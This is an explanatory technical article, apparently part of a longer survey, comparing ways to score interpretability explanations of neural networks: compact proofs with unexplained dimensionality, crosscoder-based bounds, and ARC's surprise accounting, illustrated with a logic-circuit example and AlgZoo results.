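The last column of the table is *unexplained dimensionality*. Gross and colleagues define it as the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming that the proof's claims about the network's structure are correct. A proof that runs every input makes no such claims, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰. Checking three-number combinations leaves about 2¹⁴. That number stays the same for networks that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, while running every input leaves 2¹²⁶ for the 20-number network.

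Across the 102 proofs, shorter ones tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, a correlation Gross and colleagues call suggestive. In the table, most of this correlation comes from the large gaps between the first three rows. Among the proofs that treat parts separately, the one with the fewest unexplained dimensions takes slightly more FLOPs than the others.

Unexplained dimensionality is this method's closest equivalent to the length of an explanation in bits. It measures how much a proof assumes about the network's structure, and the bound shows how much accuracy that assumption loses. Some proofs with about 2¹³ unexplained dimensions guarantee almost no accuracy. One that simplifies the direct path from the last input to the output has a bound of about 0.0003 per cent.

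A second test holds the length of the proof fixed. Several proofs treat the matrix of attention scores as having rank one. This is a good approximation because the matrix's largest singular value averages about 7,800 and its second largest about 13. The approximation is better for some networks than for others, and Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for the networks where it was better. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio of the two singular values accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in tightness. The score can therefore detect an unfaithful explanation even when the proof length stays the same. But this test applies one explanation to many networks, so it doesn't show that the method would correctly rank two explanations of the same network.

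### What stops the proofs from scaling

Longer inputs are not the main obstacle. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, but checking three-number combinations proves an accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

The part of the network that nobody understands is harder to handle. A proof has to hold in the worst case, so the program must treat any unexplained part as if it takes its most harmful values. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*. It resembles the adversarial masks in VPD, except that VPD's adversary may miss the worst case.

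These worst cases build up quickly. The matrix of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and replacing the whole product with a rank-one matrix causes little error. If the program instead replaces each factor separately and allows for the worst combination of errors, its bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the proven accuracy becomes worthless. In practice the errors mostly don't build up, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why.

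Researchers have since extended the method to other toy networks, trained on modular addition and on more general group operations. For group operations, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length, according to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026). In all of this work, researchers had to write the proof by hand for each network and task.

The 2026 paper outlines how to build a proof from a learned dictionary instead. It uses a *crosscoder*, which is like an SAE but has one set of latents that rebuilds the activations at many layers. Suppose that the rebuilt activations at one layer are within ε of the true ones. At the next layer they are within

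Kε + t

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The term t is the gap between what the layer does to the rebuilt activations and what the crosscoder rebuilds at the next layer. If K is 3 at each of four layers, an initial error of 0.01 grows to 0.81 even when t is zero.

To bound t with little computation, the proof treats each latent's effect separately and counts their joint effects at a neuron as error. The researchers tested a simple version, which keeps only the strongest latent at each neuron, on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. On average, the strongest latent accounted for 30 per cent of the combined size of all latents' contributions. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other contributions raised this to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 80 per cent with an increase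 of about 20 per cent. The resulting bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole network. The method also doesn't yet cover attention or layer normalisation, which rescales activations between layers.

In this outline, the program receives the list of active latents and only has to check that the list rebuilds the input well enough, so the computation that found the list adds nothing to the length of the proof. VPD's large selector would also add nothing under the same rule.

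### Counting surprise in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, considers proofs too strict for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that it is hard to prove a lack of structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although this is the obvious guess if the digits follow no pattern. ARC therefore wants *heuristic explanations*, which assume no further structure until someone points it out. Such an explanation gives a best estimate instead of a guaranteed bound, and new evidence can overturn it. ARC reports that a heuristic explanation of the same largest-number networks came much closer to their true accuracy than the proofs did, because it approximated the errors instead of assuming the worst.

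ARC scores these explanations by

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left once it is given.

The first term counts the bits needed for every choice or check in the explanation that could have turned out differently. The second measures how surprising the result still is, which is log₂(1/p) bits if the explanation gives it a probability of p. Together, the terms have the form of a two-part code and resemble the Bayesian information criterion, a standard statistical score that adds a penalty for free parameters to a measure of misfit.

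ARC illustrates the score with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs, so there are 256 possible combinations. Its top and bottom halves read the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every combination.

| What someone has noticed | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
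| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each combination, so 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits of surprise. Running the circuit on every combination doesn't reduce the total, because it requires 256 checks.

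It takes one bit to say that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND. An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both inputs are false, so with random inputs it outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. Each TRUE then carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

The next step compares the NOT gates in the two halves. There are 15 pairs of corresponding connections. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate, and in the other seven, either both do or neither does. Stating this takes 15 bits. This pattern implies that the two halves tend to disagree, with a correlation of −1 at the first layer. The correlation shrinks by half at each later layer, because the explanation doesn't yet specify which gates are ANDs and which are ORs, and it reaches −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.78125, which barely justifies the 15 bits.

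Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this takes another seven bits. De Morgan's laws, which describe how negation swaps AND and OR, then show that the bottom half is the negation of the top. One half is therefore always true, so the final OR always outputs TRUE and no surprise is left. The pattern of NOT gates was almost no use without the pattern of the other gates, so a search that keeps only observations with a clear immediate benefit might miss the best explanation.

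ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and negating it to get the bottom half, so there is no further structure to find. More generally, ARC compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, both measured in bits. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

### How this differs from minimum description length

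Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, has said that surprise accounting and minimum description length (MDL) share a basic idea but apply it to different problems. MDL selects a model for a dataset. For a dataset of the 256 input combinations and their outputs, MDL would choose a model that always outputs TRUE. This model is a very short description of the data, but it doesn't explain why ARC's circuit behaves as it does. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and scores explanations of its behaviour.

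If a score for comparing decompositions of a neural network rewards only short descriptions of outputs, the best-scoring explanation may have nothing to do with the network's weights. Surprise accounting lets an explanation use the network's structure, but counts every fact about that structure that could have been otherwise towards its total surprise. If a network has memorised a list of facts, ARC considers a table of them a good enough explanation unless another has lower total surprise.

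However, the number of bits depends on what someone would have expected before seeing the network. In the example, ARC treats every gate as an independent choice between two equally likely options. If one in eight of the circuits under consideration had a bottom half that negated the top, stating this fact would take 3 bits instead of 22. Hilton calls such a set of possibilities a reference class. The choice of reference class affects the surprise much as the choice of code affects a bit count. Hilton says ARC wants to allow several reference classes, perhaps even subjective ones, and acknowledges that the accounting is still partly informal.

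### Results on very small networks

In January 2026, ARC released a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases for full explanations. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These three networks read the numbers one at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each one.

ARC treats an explanation of such a network as an estimate of its accuracy, deduced from the weights rather than measured on examples. ARC judges the estimate in two ways. The first is by its total surprise, and *full understanding* means that this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. The second is by comparing its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation.

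| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Network's accuracy | ARC's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full understanding, at about 40 bits |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling; probably full understanding |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate |

In the smallest network, the difference between the two output scores is a linear function of the inputs within each of six regions. Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether four of them are larger than 1, takes 14 bits. In four of the regions, checking which input has the larger coefficient takes one more bit per region. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, a coincidence that adds 11 bits per region and brings the total to 40. From these facts, ARC used a few operations to estimate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random sampling would have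 needed tens of thousands of examples.

ARC didn't directly measure how much selection training did, so it says only that 40 bits plausibly matches it. The size of the weights in bits gives an upper limit, but the true amount of selection could be far lower. This makes it hard to confirm that even a network with ten parameters is fully understood.

In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out approximately what five of the 16 hidden neurons compute. One tracks the largest number before the most recent one, and others combine the most recent number with a maximum that leaves out one earlier number. ARC extended this idea to build a different network by hand, which reaches 99 per cent accuracy. But most of the trained network's remaining 11 neurons have denser connections, and the approximations become less accurate for more complex neurons. ARC therefore couldn't turn its partial understanding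 into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy, even though many interpretability studies would count five neurons with clear functions as a success.

Sampling is also a hard baseline to beat for this network, because running the network on 10,000 random lists would measure its accuracy with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Keane, a reader who attempted the problem, tried removing parts of the network, found that almost every removal sharply reduced its accuracy, and concluded that the network uses all its neurons. If so, a short list of important neurons may not exist.

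Large language models are much further out of reach. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director writes that nobody can yet analyse how a current large model works and predict from that how often it will solve simple maths problems. The director gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

### Computation and bits

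The two methods can rank explanations differently by length. A short explanation may need an enormous amount of computation to check, and a huge table that takes many bits to state is quick to consult. For example, Mendoza-Smith's slow search for active latents has a short description but could make a proof much longer if the program had to run it.

Apart from rounding errors, a compact proof is valid even if the explanation behind it is poor, because a poor explanation only makes the bound looser. A heuristic estimate can be too high or too low if it overlooks some structure. However, it can treat unexplained errors as random, which is often realistic and avoids adding up worst cases.

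Compact proofs and surprise accounting both require someone to choose what to explain and over which inputs. Gross and colleagues chose accuracy on random lists of numbers, but their compact-proof method allows any measure of performance. Compact proofs also depend on using FLOPs as the unit of length, and surprise accounting depends on a reference class. None of these choices refers to neurons, latents or subcomponents.

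### Could they compare latents with subcomponents?

In principle, either method could rank a transcoder account against a parameter decomposition of the same network. For the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a researcher could fix a body of text, use each account to prove an upper limit on the model's average loss, and plot the limits for both accounts against FLOPs. Alternatively, the researcher could use each account to estimate the loss and compare total surprise. Nobody appears to have published either comparison.

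The nearest attempt, which covers SAEs and transcoders, is *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026). It defines an explanation's error δ as the largest difference, in any entry of the activation vector, between the explanation's output and the output it is meant to reproduce. This maximum is taken over a region of inputs around a sentence, such as those produced by swapping words for synonyms. A search for inputs that cause large errors gives a lower bound on δ, and a formal verifier gives an upper bound.

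In GPT-2, both limits rise in later layers and are generally higher for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE only has to rebuild its own input, while a transcoder has to reproduce what an MLP computes, so this difference doesn't show that SAEs are better accounts. The score also ignores length, although length might not have conflicted with accuracy here. When Ladner and Althoff retrained an SAE to reduce the certified error, the upper limit on δ fell by about 90 per cent and the average number of active latents fell by 81 per cent, to 13.9. They did not test a parameter decomposition, and their regions are still too small to chain single-layer guarantees into one for the whole network.

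A proof about lists of numbers can save computation by covering millions of inputs at once. For the four-layer model on a fixed text, running the model already proves its exact loss at about 130 million FLOPs per token, so a proof is useful only if it takes fewer. Applying the encoders of the transcoders with 32,768 latents takes about 200 million FLOPs per token, so the program would have to receive the lists of active latents instead of computing them.

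Proofs based on the two accounts would also lose tightness for different reasons. A proof based on transcoders has to bound the gap between each transcoder and the MLP it replaces. VPD has no such gap, because its subcomponents and remainders sum to the original weights, but a proof based on it has to bound the effect of the subcomponents it ignores. If the proof let those subcomponents take any strength that VPD's masks permit, the bound would be useless, because Bushnaq and colleagues' adversary found masks that ruin the model's predictions.

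Surprise accounting would penalise both transcoders and VPD for the size of their dictionaries. ARC suggests that a heuristic explanation's free parameters could be those of a model of the activations, used similarly to an SAE, and that gradient descent could choose them to minimise total surprise. Even the smaller transcoders on the four-layer model have more dictionary entries than the MLPs they describe have weights. If every entry counts as a free parameter with the same precision as a weight, specifying these dictionaries takes more bits than training could have put into the MLPs, so the transcoders can't meet ARC's standard of full understanding. VPD's starting dictionary is also larger than the matrices it decomposes, though most of its subcomponents are never used.

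Even if someone overcame these problems, the score would depend on the skill of whoever turned the account into a proof or an estimate. In the experiments on lists of numbers, averaging raised the proven accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with the same unexplained dimensionality and about the same number of FLOPs. A difference of this size between transcoders and subcomponents might therefore reflect a cleverer proof instead of a better decomposition. An automatic recipe would remove the difference in skill, but the one for crosscoders begins by giving each latent a separate effect on the next layer. Subcomponents don't come in that form, so anyone using the recipe to judge them would again be assuming that one kind of unit is right.
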